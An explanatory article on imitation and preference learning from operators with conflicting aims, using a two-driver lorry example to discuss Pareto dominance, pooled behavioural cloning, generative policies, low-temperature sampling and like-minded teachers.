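# Learning a single policy from human operators with different preferences

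## What does it mean to learn one policy from people who want different things?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from records of people performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to program. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early success from 1988, when a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University learned to drive a vehicle by mapping images to actions. In preference learning, a related branch, a system learns from people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Language model developers use these judgements to steer how chatbots answer.

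Both branches usually draw on many people. A system's operators are the people whose recorded actions or judgements train it. Its users are the people it serves once trained, and a user may never have supplied any data. Osa and colleagues note that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single expert. With several experts, somebody has to decide whom to imitate or how to combine them. Operators often want different things and rarely write down what they want, so this decision tends to happen inside the training procedure, without anyone deliberately making it.

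### Two drivers and a lorry

*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of imitation from experts with conflicting aims. It describes a hypothetical driving dataset recorded from two operators, one who prioritizes speed and another who prioritizes safety.

At every moment the car is in some state $x$, which includes its position and speed, the road, and the traffic around it. The driver takes an action $a$, such as braking or pulling out. A demonstration is a record of the states an operator encountered and the actions they took. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid x)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it always gives the same action in the same state, and stochastic otherwise.

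To judge a policy on both speed and safety, one gives each action a vector reward, a list of scores with one entry per objective. The scores then add up over time, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(x_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(x_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(x_2,a_2) + \cdots \big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The policy's expected return, $J(\pi)$, is a vector, which here has one number for speed and one for safety.

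A second quantity matters as much for learning. The occupancy of a policy measures how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted in the same way. For a state and an action together, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues define it as

$$\mu^\pi(x,a) = (1-\gamma)\big(\, p_0(x,a) + \gamma\, p_1(x,a) + \gamma^2\, p_2(x,a) + \cdots \big)$$

where $p_t(x,a)$ is the probability that a car following the policy is in state $x$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes all the occupancies sum to 1. Occupancy decides what ends up in the data. A fast driver keeps catching up with slower vehicles, so that driver's records contain many more moments spent behind a lorry than the cautious driver's do, even on the same road.

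Take one such moment. A slow lorry is ahead on a two-lane road, and for simplicity the whole encounter counts as a single decision with three possible actions. The scores are invented for illustration, as (speed, safety):

- overtake at once: (1, 0)
- stay behind the lorry all the way: (0, 1)
- wait for a stretch with a passing lane and overtake there: (0.6, 0.6)

These pairs don't determine which action is best. That depends on a utility function, which turns each pair into a single number for how much a person values it. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. If a person puts weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety, overtaking at once is worth $w$, staying behind is worth $1-w$, and waiting is worth 0.6 for any $w$. Overtaking is therefore best when $w$ is above 0.6, staying behind is best when $w$ is below 0.4, and waiting is best in between. The two operators are at opposite ends of the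 range of $w$, though neither needs to know their own weight. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) points out that a utility function may determine a person's choice even when it stays hidden in their thinking.

Some policies can be compared without weighting the objectives. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose the car tosses a fair coin between overtaking at once and staying behind. Its average score is (0.5, 0.5). Waiting for the passing lane scores higher on both objectives, so it dominates the coin toss. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, which includes all three plain actions. Roijers and colleagues show that a dominated policy is never the best choice under any utility function that rises with each objective. Anyone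 who wants more speed and more safety therefore has reason to reject the coin toss, however they trade one against the other.

Utility functions need not be weighted sums, and using another form can change which policy is best. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a traveller who wants a good balance on average over many journeys from one who wants a good balance on each journey. Suppose we lower the score for waiting to (0.4, 0.4) and both travellers care only about the worse of their two scores. The first traveller prefers the coin toss, because its worse average score is 0.5, against 0.4 for waiting. The second prefers to wait, because every toss leaves one of the two scores at zero. Two people can therefore agree on the objectives, and even share a utility function, and still want different driving.

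### Copying actions and learning from comparisons

The plainest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. Among all the policies available, the learner picks the one that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(x,a) \in D} \log \pi(a \mid x)$$

Cloning fits the policy by maximum likelihood. Suppose the data $D$ contain ten visits to one state, with seven decisions to overtake and three to stay behind. If $p$ is the probability of overtaking, the learner maximises $7\log p + 3\log(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.7$. Cloning returns the observed frequencies, at least when the model is free to treat each state separately. The calculation does not use speed or safety, so nobody has to write down a reward. This omission is a weakness when there are several operators, because the frequencies in their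 combined records can amount to a dominated policy. The main alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to recover the hidden objectives behind the demonstrations and then looks for a policy that serves them.

Comparisons are a different sort of evidence. Here the operator produces no behaviour. The operator sees two candidates, perhaps two clips of a car behind a lorry or two answers to the same question, and says which is better. People can do this for things they could never do themselves. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual next step for language models. A reward model, meaning a learned function $r$ that scores outputs, is fitted so as to predict the recorded comparisons. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

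$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The chance that a person prefers response $y$ to $y'$ is the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' rewards. Equal rewards give a chance of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Fitting $r$ again uses maximum likelihood. Further training then moves the language model towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

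Cloning yields a policy directly, while comparisons yield a score that somebody still has to optimise. Neither kind of data shows whether operators disagree with one another or are each inconsistent. Suppose 73% of the recorded comparisons favour the clip in which the car overtakes. Each operator might favour it 73% of the time, or 73% of operators might always favour it and the rest never. Bradley–Terry fits the same reward difference of about 1 in both cases, because it has one reward function and no term for the operator. Halpern and colleagues describe this practice as assuming that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around a common truth. A frequency of 0.7 in cloned driving data is ambiguous in the same way.

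### Why two operators act differently in the same state

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on why people differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the influences on people's judgements, and it distinguishes labelling mistakes from cases where different outputs are right for different people. Most differences between drivers come from skill, information, habit, attitude to risk, and values.

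A novice and a veteran driver may both want a quick, safe trip, but the novice still brakes late. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. Each demonstrator $i$ has an expertise level $\alpha_i$, the probability that any recorded state-action pair came from the one optimal policy. The remaining pairs come from a suboptimal policy that all demonstrators share. Each demonstrator's data therefore mix the same two policies in different proportions, and the task is to recover the optimal one. This is surely the right aim for differences of skill, since even the novice does not want a car that brakes late.

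It would be a bad model of the speed operator and the safety operator. Their records could also separate neatly into two components, but unlabelled data do not reveal which component is optimal, so in Pan and colleagues' method an expert checks a few samples to decide. With our two operators, that expert's own driving preferences would implicitly define competence.

Operators can also appear to disagree because they responded to something the data doesn't record. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example using highway data filmed from drones. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver was also reacting to. The driver may therefore act differently in two moments that look identical in the data, and be right both times. In the paper's smallest worked example,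 where every variable is either 0 or 1, the driver earns a reward of 1 every time, but a policy that perfectly copies the recorded frequencies of the driver's actions earns 0.5 on average, no better than guessing. The solution is to record the tail light, not to train separate policies for drivers who brake and drivers who don't, because the difference in braking comes from what the drivers saw rather than what they wanted.

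Habit is harder to spot because a routine looks like a preference in the data. Someone who has taken the same road to work for ten years may never have compared it with another. In the closest research, which concerns recorded judgements, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). People may also read the question differently, with some taking "helpful" to mean informative and others comforting. On the researchers' account, genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time, hold when the question is reworded, predict what people actually choose and fit with their related attitudes. Only these preferences call for the tools of pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that reflect or serve people with differing values.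 The same checks would make sense for driving. If a driver drops a habit as soon as someone points out a better road, the habit was probably not worth copying.

People can also differ in their attitude to risk. Two drivers who rank every certain outcome the same way may still choose differently between a route that always takes 40 minutes and one that takes either 20 or 60 at even odds. Methods that infer people's objectives typically assume that people care only about the average, which would make both drivers indifferent between these routes. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and allows for a range of attitudes, from risk neutrality to planning for the worst case.

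The remaining differences are in values, where operators know the same facts, drive equally well, and have thought about it, but want different things. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that preference data should capture this plurality of values, and that discarding disagreement as error removes it.

Of the five causes, only differences in values and in attitude to risk are reasons to want different policies. If operators differ in skill, we should want one better policy; if they differ in information, we need better records. Habit is not a strong reason either way. Even a real difference in values does not always justify a different policy. A passenger who accepts more danger for a faster trip is choosing partly for the cyclist outside, who has not agreed to it. The data are also not labelled by cause. A car may stay behind a lorry because the driver is a nervous beginner,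 because the driver can see an oncoming van that no sensor recorded, or because the safety operator is acting on principle.

### Four meanings of "faithful"

Suppose we have established that the two operators differ in values, and a developer promises a model that represents both faithfully. This promise could mean at least four things.

Learning one policy from operators who want different things could mean that the model reproduces each operator on request, so that the car drives like the safety operator when asked to. It could also mean that the model reproduces the mix of behaviour in the population, so that if half the operators overtake, the car overtakes half the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) takes this view of human judgements, arguing that an automated grader should predict the full distribution of opinion. A third possibility is that the model serves an agreed aggregate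 of the operators' interests. This requires an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. Or it could mean only that the model avoids dominated behaviour, which is choosing an option when another is better on every objective.

These differ in the lorry case. Suppose the two operators provide equal amounts of data, the original scores still apply, and there is an agreement to weight speed and safety equally.

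| Behaviour behind the lorry | Each operator on request | Mix in the population | Agreed aggregate | No dominated behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always overtakes at once | No | No | No | Yes |
| Overtakes or stays behind at even odds | No | Yes | No | No |
| Always waits for the passing lane | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obeys a switch with a setting for each operator | Yes | Only if chance sets the switch | No | Yes, at each setting |

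The car that always overtakes passes the last test even though it ignores the safety operator completely, so avoiding dominated behaviour is only a minimal requirement. The even-odds car exactly matches the statistics of the two operators' behaviour, but waiting for the passing lane would serve both objectives better.

The car that waits is perhaps the oddest case, because waiting serves the agreed aggregate best even though neither operator ever did it. Cloning could not find this policy from their behaviour behind the lorry, since maximum likelihood gives no probability to an action that never occurs in the records for that state. Finding it requires some account of what the operators wanted. It also requires that they actually agree on the weights, because with a weight of 0.7 on speed, overtaking at once would score best on the aggregate.

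Reproducing people on request can also fail to meet the floor. If we add an operator who tailgates the lorry for miles, with a score of (0, 0.5), an exact copy of this person is a dominated policy, because staying behind at a proper distance is just as fast and safer.

The mix depends on whom the developer recorded. If nine tenths of the data come from people who like speed, the car will overtake nine times in ten, whatever its users prefer. Mixing individual decisions can also produce trips that neither operator ever drove. If the car tosses a coin at each of two lorries, it will overtake one and wait behind the other on half of its trips. Roijers and colleagues describe an alternative called a mixture policy, which picks one complete policy at random and then sticks to it.

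### One policy, or one model that contains several

No single policy can reproduce both operators at the lorry. One overtakes with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, but $\pi(a \mid x)$ can assign only one probability to overtaking. The switch solves this by adding an input $c$ that specifies whose preferences to follow, so the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid x, c)$. Each setting of $c$ gives a different policy, though one neural network with shared parameters can represent them all. This is called a conditioned policy. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) describes one example, a single network that takes the desired compromise as an input.

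"One model" and "one policy" are therefore different claims, and people who say that one system can serve everybody often mean the first. Formally, the model with the switch becomes a single policy again if the setting $c$ is counted as part of the state. The practical question is whether the system has information, when it acts, about whose wishes should count. Hayes and colleagues make a similar distinction. If the utility function is known in advance and unlikely to change, one policy is enough. If it is unknown or may shift, they recommend computing a set of policies and choosing among them later.

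A private car can have such a switch, but a bus cannot follow each passenger's preferences on request, because thirty people share one route and one speed. Somebody has to pick a single policy for all of them.

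## What goes wrong when everyone's demonstrations are pooled?

The easiest way to get a single policy for a bus is to put every driver's records into one dataset and clone the lot. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that this can go wrong in a way that more data won't fix. They assume that every operator is an expert, meaning that each one's policy lies on the Pareto front. With $\pi_{\text{out}}$ standing for the pooled clone, their theorem states that there is a task, and a policy $\pi^\star$ for that task, such that for every objective $i$

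$$J_i(\pi^\star) \;\ge\; J_i(\pi_{\text{out}}) + \frac{1}{3(1-\gamma)}$$

The clone falls short on all the objectives at once, by a margin that grows as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### A better action that neither expert took

The proof uses three actions and a single state, in which the same decision repeats forever. Action $a_1$ gives a reward of (1, 0), $a_2$ gives (0, 1), and $a_3$ gives (0.83, 0.83), or five sixths on each objective. The first expert always plays $a_1$, the second always plays $a_2$, and each supplies half of the data. The clone copies these frequencies, so it plays $a_1$ half the time and $a_2$ the other half.

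With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted return is ten times the reward per step. The experts earn (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the clone earns (5, 5). A policy that always played $a_3$ would earn (8.33, 8.33). More data doesn't help because two records, one from each expert, already produce this clone with no estimation error.

The clone is worse than $a_3$ for both experts. If the first expert puts a weight of 0.9 on the first objective, their own policy is worth 9 to them, $a_3$ is worth 8.33, and the clone is worth 5. The values are the same for the second expert if they put a weight of 0.9 on the second objective. Each expert loses 4 with the clone, nearly half the value of their own policy, but would lose only 0.67 with $a_3$.

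The clone is still dominated when the data are uneven. If nine tenths of the records come from the first expert, the clone earns (9, 1). Playing $a_3$ alone no longer dominates this, but playing $a_3$ 60% of the time and $a_1$ otherwise does, since it earns (9, 5).

Now let $a_3$ pay (0.4, 0.4) and leave everything else alone.

| Policy | Return if $a_3$ pays (0.83, 0.83) | Return if $a_3$ pays (0.4, 0.4) |
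|---|---|---|
| First expert, always $a_1$ | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Second expert, always $a_2$ | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Pooled clone | (5, 5), dominated | (5, 5), undominated |
| Always $a_3$ | (8.33, 8.33) | (4, 4) |

In the second case, no policy dominates the clone. The two scores sum to 1 per step for $a_1$ or $a_2$ and to 0.8 for $a_3$, so no policy's two returns can sum to more than 10. The clone's returns sum to 10, and a policy that dominated it would need a higher sum. The experts are now neighbours on the front, and mixing neighbours is harmless. The experts, data and training are the same as in the first case, so mixing did harm there only because there was a better compromise that neither expert used.

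The theorem therefore shows that pooling can produce a dominated policy, but not that it usually does. That depends on how often a compromise beats alternating between two extremes, as it probably often does in driving. A car that spends half its time at 40 km/h and half at 80 covers the same distance as one at a steady 60, but needs about a third more energy to overcome air resistance, because the power required rises with the cube of speed. In Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' simulated tasks, pooled cloning did fail to reach the Pareto front.

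Training a separate policy on each expert's demonstrations would not find the compromise, $a_3$, because no demonstration contains it. One policy would play $a_1$ and the other $a_2$. Both policies are undominated, and each is the best choice for somebody, but a user who wants balance and receives one of the two at random still gets (5, 5) on average.

### Mixing at every decision, or once per trip

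The one-state example leaves out a problem that grows with the number of decisions. A clone that tosses a coin at each of two lorries already drives half of its trips as neither operator would. With five lorries, and the records split evenly at each, its chance of driving the whole trip as one of the two operators would is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{5} = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

and for $k$ independent points of disagreement it is $2 \times (1/2)^k$. With ten lorries, only one trip in 512 matches either operator. On the rest the car is bold at some lorries and timid at others, with no pattern that either operator would recognise. An unequal split slows the decline: if 90% of the records come from the fast operator, the chance of a consistent trip past five lorries is about 59%.

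The calculation assumes that one choice does not affect the situation in which the next is made. That is reasonable for choices about lorries several miles apart, but wrong for decisions within one manoeuvre. Once the car has pulled out, its position shows what it chose, and almost all the records from that position come from people who overtake. *Real-Time Iteration Scheme for Diffusion Policy* (2025) makes this point about robots, whose options narrow as they move because they cannot follow two courses at once.

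A mixture policy follows one randomly drawn operator throughout, so its average return is the mean of the two operators' returns. Averaging the two policies at each state can give a much lower return. For example, a robot might start in the middle of a corridor with a door three steps away at each end. One operator always walks left, where the door gives a reward of 1 on the first objective, and the other always walks right, where the door gives a reward of 1 on the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the mixture policy reaches a door in three steps and has an average return of (0.36, 0.36). The averaged policy moves left or right with equal probability at every step, so it needs nine steps on average and its average return is (0.23, 0.23).

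Sheebaelhamd and colleagues distinguish these two outcomes as the average occupancy and the average policy, and they point out that the return of the average policy can sag well below the front. Pooled cloning need not sag that far. With equal amounts of data, and a model free to treat each state separately, the clone's probabilities in the limit of unlimited data are

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(a \mid x) = \frac{\mu^{1}(x,a) + \mu^{2}(x,a)}{\nu^{1}(x) + \nu^{2}(x)}$$

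where $\mu^{1}$ and $\mu^{2}$ are the two experts' occupancies and $\nu(x)$ is the total occupancy of state $x$ over all actions. Each expert counts in proportion to how often they visit the state. One step to the left of the corridor's middle, only the first operator has left any records, so the clone keeps walking left. A policy with these probabilities has exactly the average of the two experts' occupancies, so it earns exactly the average of their returns.

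Under these ideal conditions, the patchwork trips lose no reward on average. The car switches from one expert to the other only in states that both visit, and from there its expected reward is whatever the second expert would have earned. Problems arise when the model cannot see the whole state or does not distinguish between neighbouring states. For example, a network that treats the middle three positions of the corridor as one place will still be choosing at random after its first step.

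Some people would even prefer the patchwork to a car that follows one operator throughout. One example is a traveller who cares only about the lower of the two total scores for each trip. Suppose there are five lorries, scored as before, with (1, 0) for overtaking and (0, 1) for staying behind. If the car follows one operator throughout, the lower score is zero on every trip. If it tosses a coin at each lorry, the lower score averages about 1.6 and is zero on one trip in 16. Waiting for the passing lane each time scores (0.6, 0.6) per lorry, so the lower score is 3 on every trip.

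### Policies that can represent both options

When there are only a few distinct actions, a cloned policy at least picks one that somebody took. The simplest way to clone continuous actions, such as steering angles, is regression, which minimises squared error and so predicts the mean. If half of the operators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the policy steers straight into it. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained a surgical robot on demonstrations of two different ways to grasp tissue. Their regression policy averaged the two and never succeeded.

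Roboticists usually address this with a generative policy, which samples an action from a learned distribution. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action, while a flow-matching policy learns a velocity field that transforms the noise into an action. Different noise can lead to different actions, so in principle one model can represent both routes around the obstacle, or both operators' behavior. Other policies use a latent code, a hidden variable that represents the choice between behaviors. The model draws a code at random, and a decoder turns the code and the observation into an action. Most of these policies also use action chunking, predicting a short sequence of future actions at once.

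A policy that can represent both options may still lose one during training. With latent codes, training includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ that pulls the code's distribution towards one that doesn't depend on the recorded action, so that codes drawn at random will work after training. Datres and colleagues prove that, for the usual form of this penalty, the information a code carries about the action is at most a constant divided by $\beta$. Distinguishing two equally common options takes one bit, and distinguishing sixteen takes four, so a strong penalty erases the distinction. They judge that the default setting in ACT, a popular chunking policy, probably leaves only one option.

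Diffusion and flow policies have a geometric version of the problem. A smooth map from noise to actions must send some noise to actions between the demonstrated ones, which may hit the obstacle. On the two hardest navigation tasks that Datres and colleagues built, each with sixteen valid routes, generative policies found nearly all the routes but succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time.

The data may also contain too few actions per observation for a policy to learn the alternatives. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a typical dataset pairs each observation with a single action. Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, built an artificial task with four equally good kinds of action in every situation and trained diffusion policies on 1,000 records. When each observation came with one action,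 the policy memorised that action and ignored the other three kinds. It spread its choices evenly over all four kinds when the 1,000 records instead covered ten observations with 100 actions each. With 100,000 records, the difference disappeared.

This suggests that when operators' demonstrations are pooled, a policy that memorises one action per observation will copy whichever operator happened to pass through each spot. It may be fast at one bend and cautious at the next without representing a choice between them. Chia and colleagues' remedy is to ask the demonstrator for several actions from the same state. This works in simulation or with a motion planner, but not on a real motorway, where the same situation can't be replayed to see what another driver would have done.

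A diffusion policy's success on standard robot benchmarks is little evidence that it can handle operators who want different things, because the demonstrations in those benchmarks rarely seem to contain more than one option per situation. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow-based policies with regression policies of the same architecture on 28 common benchmarks and found that they performed about equally on most. They found no distinct options at states chosen to be ambiguous. Replacing the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered success only from 97% to 95% on one task and from 80% to 76% on another, which would be very unlikely if the mean fell between two incompatible strategies. Datres and colleagues used clustering to estimate 1.0 to 1.2 options per situation in five popular simulation datasets, compared with 2.3 in their tissue-grasping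 data.

### Staying with one choice

Even a generative policy that learns several options can switch between them partway through a task. *WarmPrior* (Kang, Kim et al., 2026) shows this with a toy task in which six demonstrations pass two obstacles, three going above and three below. The policy observes only its horizontal position. A policy trained with regression drives through the obstacles. One trained with flow matching learns both routes but chooses again at each step, so it switches back and forth between them.

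Choosing actions in chunks helps, but only within each chunk. On Transport, a simulated manipulation task with demonstrations from several people, Kang and colleagues' baseline succeeded 23.3% of the time with chunks of eight actions and 1.3% when it chose one action at a time. Conflict between the demonstrators may not explain the whole drop, since removing chunks also hurt the policy on other tasks.

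The joins between chunks can also be rough. *SEAM* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured jerk, or abruptness of motion, in a large robot model called π0.5. Jerk averaged 0.195 where one chunk met the next and 0.094 inside chunks. Averaging the overlapping predictions made the motion very smooth, but success fell from 94.8% to 82.7%. Nudging each new chunk towards the unused end of the previous one cut jerk at the joins by 28%, with success at 95.7%. Zhan and colleagues attribute the rough joins to chunks that follow incompatible strategies. That may not be the full explanation, because their tasks come from LIBERO, one of the benchmarks where Datres and colleagues found almost no situations with more than one option.

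Similar problems occur in driving. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a basic diffusion policy that could express conflicting left and right decisions but was inconsistent in complex urban navigation. *RAD-2* (2026) addresses frequent switching between planned trajectories by making the car keep its existing plan for a fixed time before choosing again.

Giving the policy memory addresses the cause more directly. In *IntentVLA*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe that people vary from one episode to the next but usually stick to a choice within an episode, while a policy that sees only the current image has no record of the choice it has already made. If $M$ continuations look equally plausible and the policy picks afresh each time, two successive picks differ with probability $1 - 1/M$, which is one half for two operators. They built twelve simulated tasks in which the current image is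 ambiguous but the previous half-second or so usually isn't. A policy without memory succeeded 9.0% of the time, and one with a compact record of recent images succeeded 45.8%. The ambiguity in these tasks comes from what the robot was doing, such as whether it was moving the bread in its gripper to the pan or back to the plate, and not from people having different values. Still, the same remedy should help with operators whose style shows in the last few seconds of driving, though it would need a much longer memory to help with lorries ten miles apart.

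Memory can also cause failures. In Kang and colleagues' toy task, a policy given its own past actions as input kept to one route, but small errors added up until it drifted away from anything in the demonstrations. *MOON* (2026) describes related failures, including policies that repeat the expert's previous action and a driving policy that learned from its own speed that a stopped car tends to stay stopped.

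### What a perfectly consistent policy earns

Suppose engineers solve all of this, and a generative policy draws one operator at the start of each episode and copies that person flawlessly to the end. If it draws the first operator with probability $\lambda$, its expected return is

$$J = \lambda\, J(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\, J(\pi_2)$$

In the three-action example with equal data, half of the episodes earn (10, 0) and half earn (0, 10). The average is (5, 5), the same as the incoherent clone earned, while always playing $a_3$ earns (8.33, 8.33). Changing $\lambda$ only moves the result along the straight line between the two experts, and $a_3$ lies above that line. A better model of the data can't close the gap, because the data never contain $a_3$. Consistency makes each episode look like something a person would do, which matters a great deal when switching halfway means hitting an obstacle,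 but it doesn't change which actions people recorded.

Regression is cruder than a generative policy but sometimes does better. If half of the operators drive at 40 km/h and half at 80, a faithful generative policy reproduces both speeds, while regression averages them to 60 and uses less energy over the same average distance. Averaging can steer a car into an obstacle, but here it produces a good compromise that neither group used. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the operators' objectives, which cloning doesn't take into account.

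## When does data from many people make the policy better?

Pooling fails in the three-action example because the experts want different things. Suppose instead that all the drivers want the same thing but sometimes make mistakes. At a junction with two options, each driver independently picks the better one 60% of the time. A majority vote among 11 drivers picks it 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 picks it 98% of the time, because most of the drivers rarely make independent mistakes at once.

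A pooled clone reproduces the observed frequencies, so it still chooses well only 60% of the time, whether the data come from one driver or a thousand. To benefit from having more drivers, the learner has to choose the most common action in each situation.

### Sampling at low temperature

Generative models have a setting that does this. At temperature $\tau$, a model usually samples actions with probabilities

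$$\pi_\tau(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$, these are the learned probabilities. Lowering the temperature favours actions that are already common: a 60% action gets 69% of the probability at $\tau = 0.5$ and 98% at $\tau = 0.1$. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the model always takes the most common action, as a vote would.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) examine when a cloned model can earn a higher average reward than every expert in its data. They prove that it can't at temperature $\tau = 1$ if all the experts face the same situations equally often, because the clone's reward is then the average of the experts' rewards. At a low enough temperature, the model does outperform every expert if always taking the most common action earns more than the best expert does.

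They tested this on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three models, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and gave them each game only as a string of moves, with no board and no rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, which fits the idea that weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders.

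The third model did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not diverse enough, and they found less variety in the higher-rated group's moves in common positions. Three datasets are weak evidence for this explanation, but the reasoning is sound, because a majority vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters make.

The chess result may not come entirely from combining many players' games, either. The same paper proves that a clone of a single expert who errs at random can outperform that expert when sampled at low temperature, because one person's mistakes are also spread across different actions. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of having many players.

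Chess players also agree on what counts as winning. If 60% of drivers overtake the lorry because they value speed and 40% stay behind because they value safety, a low-temperature clone always overtakes. That is better than choosing randomly between the two actions, which is dominated, but it gives the cautious drivers no influence. If the majority changes from one lorry to the next, the car still switches between the two preferences. Voting also cannot select the compromise $a_3$, because nobody in the data took it.

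### People who know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up the chess work using invented facts about fictional people and places. They trained the language model GPT-2 on text from simulated experts, who each knew a fraction of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but close to 20% at temperature 1.

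A vote works here even though most experts are wrong about any given fact, because around 20 of the 100 experts agree on the right answer while the other 80 are split among many wrong ones. Real errors are less scattered. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions.

Pooling can still help in that case if people mostly contribute where they are competent. Suppose two experts each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each scores 70% over both fields. If each writes 80% of the material in their own field, a pooled clone is right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$ of the time, even at temperature 1. The earlier impossibility proof does not apply, because the experts no longer face the same questions equally often. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues give the condition

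$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(a)$ is the reward that expert $a$ earns on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the data on $x$ that comes from $a$. In other words, the better expert on a question should tend to supply more of its data.

A pooled driving policy weights each operator in a given state by how often they visit that state. This helps if the people who drive on icy mountain roads are the ones who are good at it. It does harm when poor driving leads to the state. For example, a novice who keeps stalling on hills will supply most of the data on hill restarts.

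### Teachers who nearly agree

Between a shared goal and a real conflict lies the case where people want roughly the same thing. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, describe each state and action by $d$ features, $\phi(x,a)$, and assume a true reward $w^\star \cdot \phi(x,a)$. Teacher $i$ has slightly different weights,

$$w_i = w^\star + \eta_i$$

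where $\eta_i$ is random noise, drawn independently for each teacher. Every teacher then acts optimally for their own weights. These teachers make no mistakes in acting, only in what they value.

The learner looks for a policy that matches the teachers' feature expectations. A policy's feature expectation, $\mu(\pi)$, is the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average. Because the reward is linear in the features, the true return of any policy is $w^\star \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectation earn the same return, even though nobody knows $w^\star$. A policy that matches the teachers' average therefore earns as much as a mixture policy that picks a teacher at random for each trip. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the mixture's return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, given one long enough record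 from each of

$$n \ge \frac{72\, d \ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^2}$$

teachers. With two features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 53,000 teachers with 36 steps each. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer will often do.

The mixture itself is nearly optimal if the noise is small. Teacher $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ is at least as good as the truly optimal $\pi^\star$ under the teacher's own weights, so $w_i \cdot \mu(\pi_i) \ge w_i \cdot \mu(\pi^\star)$. Substituting $w^\star + \eta_i$ for $w_i$ and rearranging gives

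$$w^\star \cdot \mu(\pi^\star) - w^\star \cdot \mu(\pi_i) \;\le\; \eta_i \cdot \big(\mu(\pi_i) - \mu(\pi^\star)\big)$$

The left side is the true return lost by following teacher $i$, and the right side is small when the noise is small. If every feature lies between $-1$ and 1 and the noise on each weight has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average loss is at most $2d\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a bound that also grows in proportion to $d\sigma$.

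Adding teachers doesn't close this gap, because the mixture still includes everyone's misjudgements. A vote may not close it either. In one family of their test problems, a balanced action has features (1, 1) and two extreme actions have features such as (2, −0.5) and (−0.5, 2). With true weights of (1, 1), the balanced action is worth 2 and the extremes are worth 1.5 each. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, only about 22% of teachers choose the balanced action and about 39% choose each extreme, so a vote would pick an extreme.

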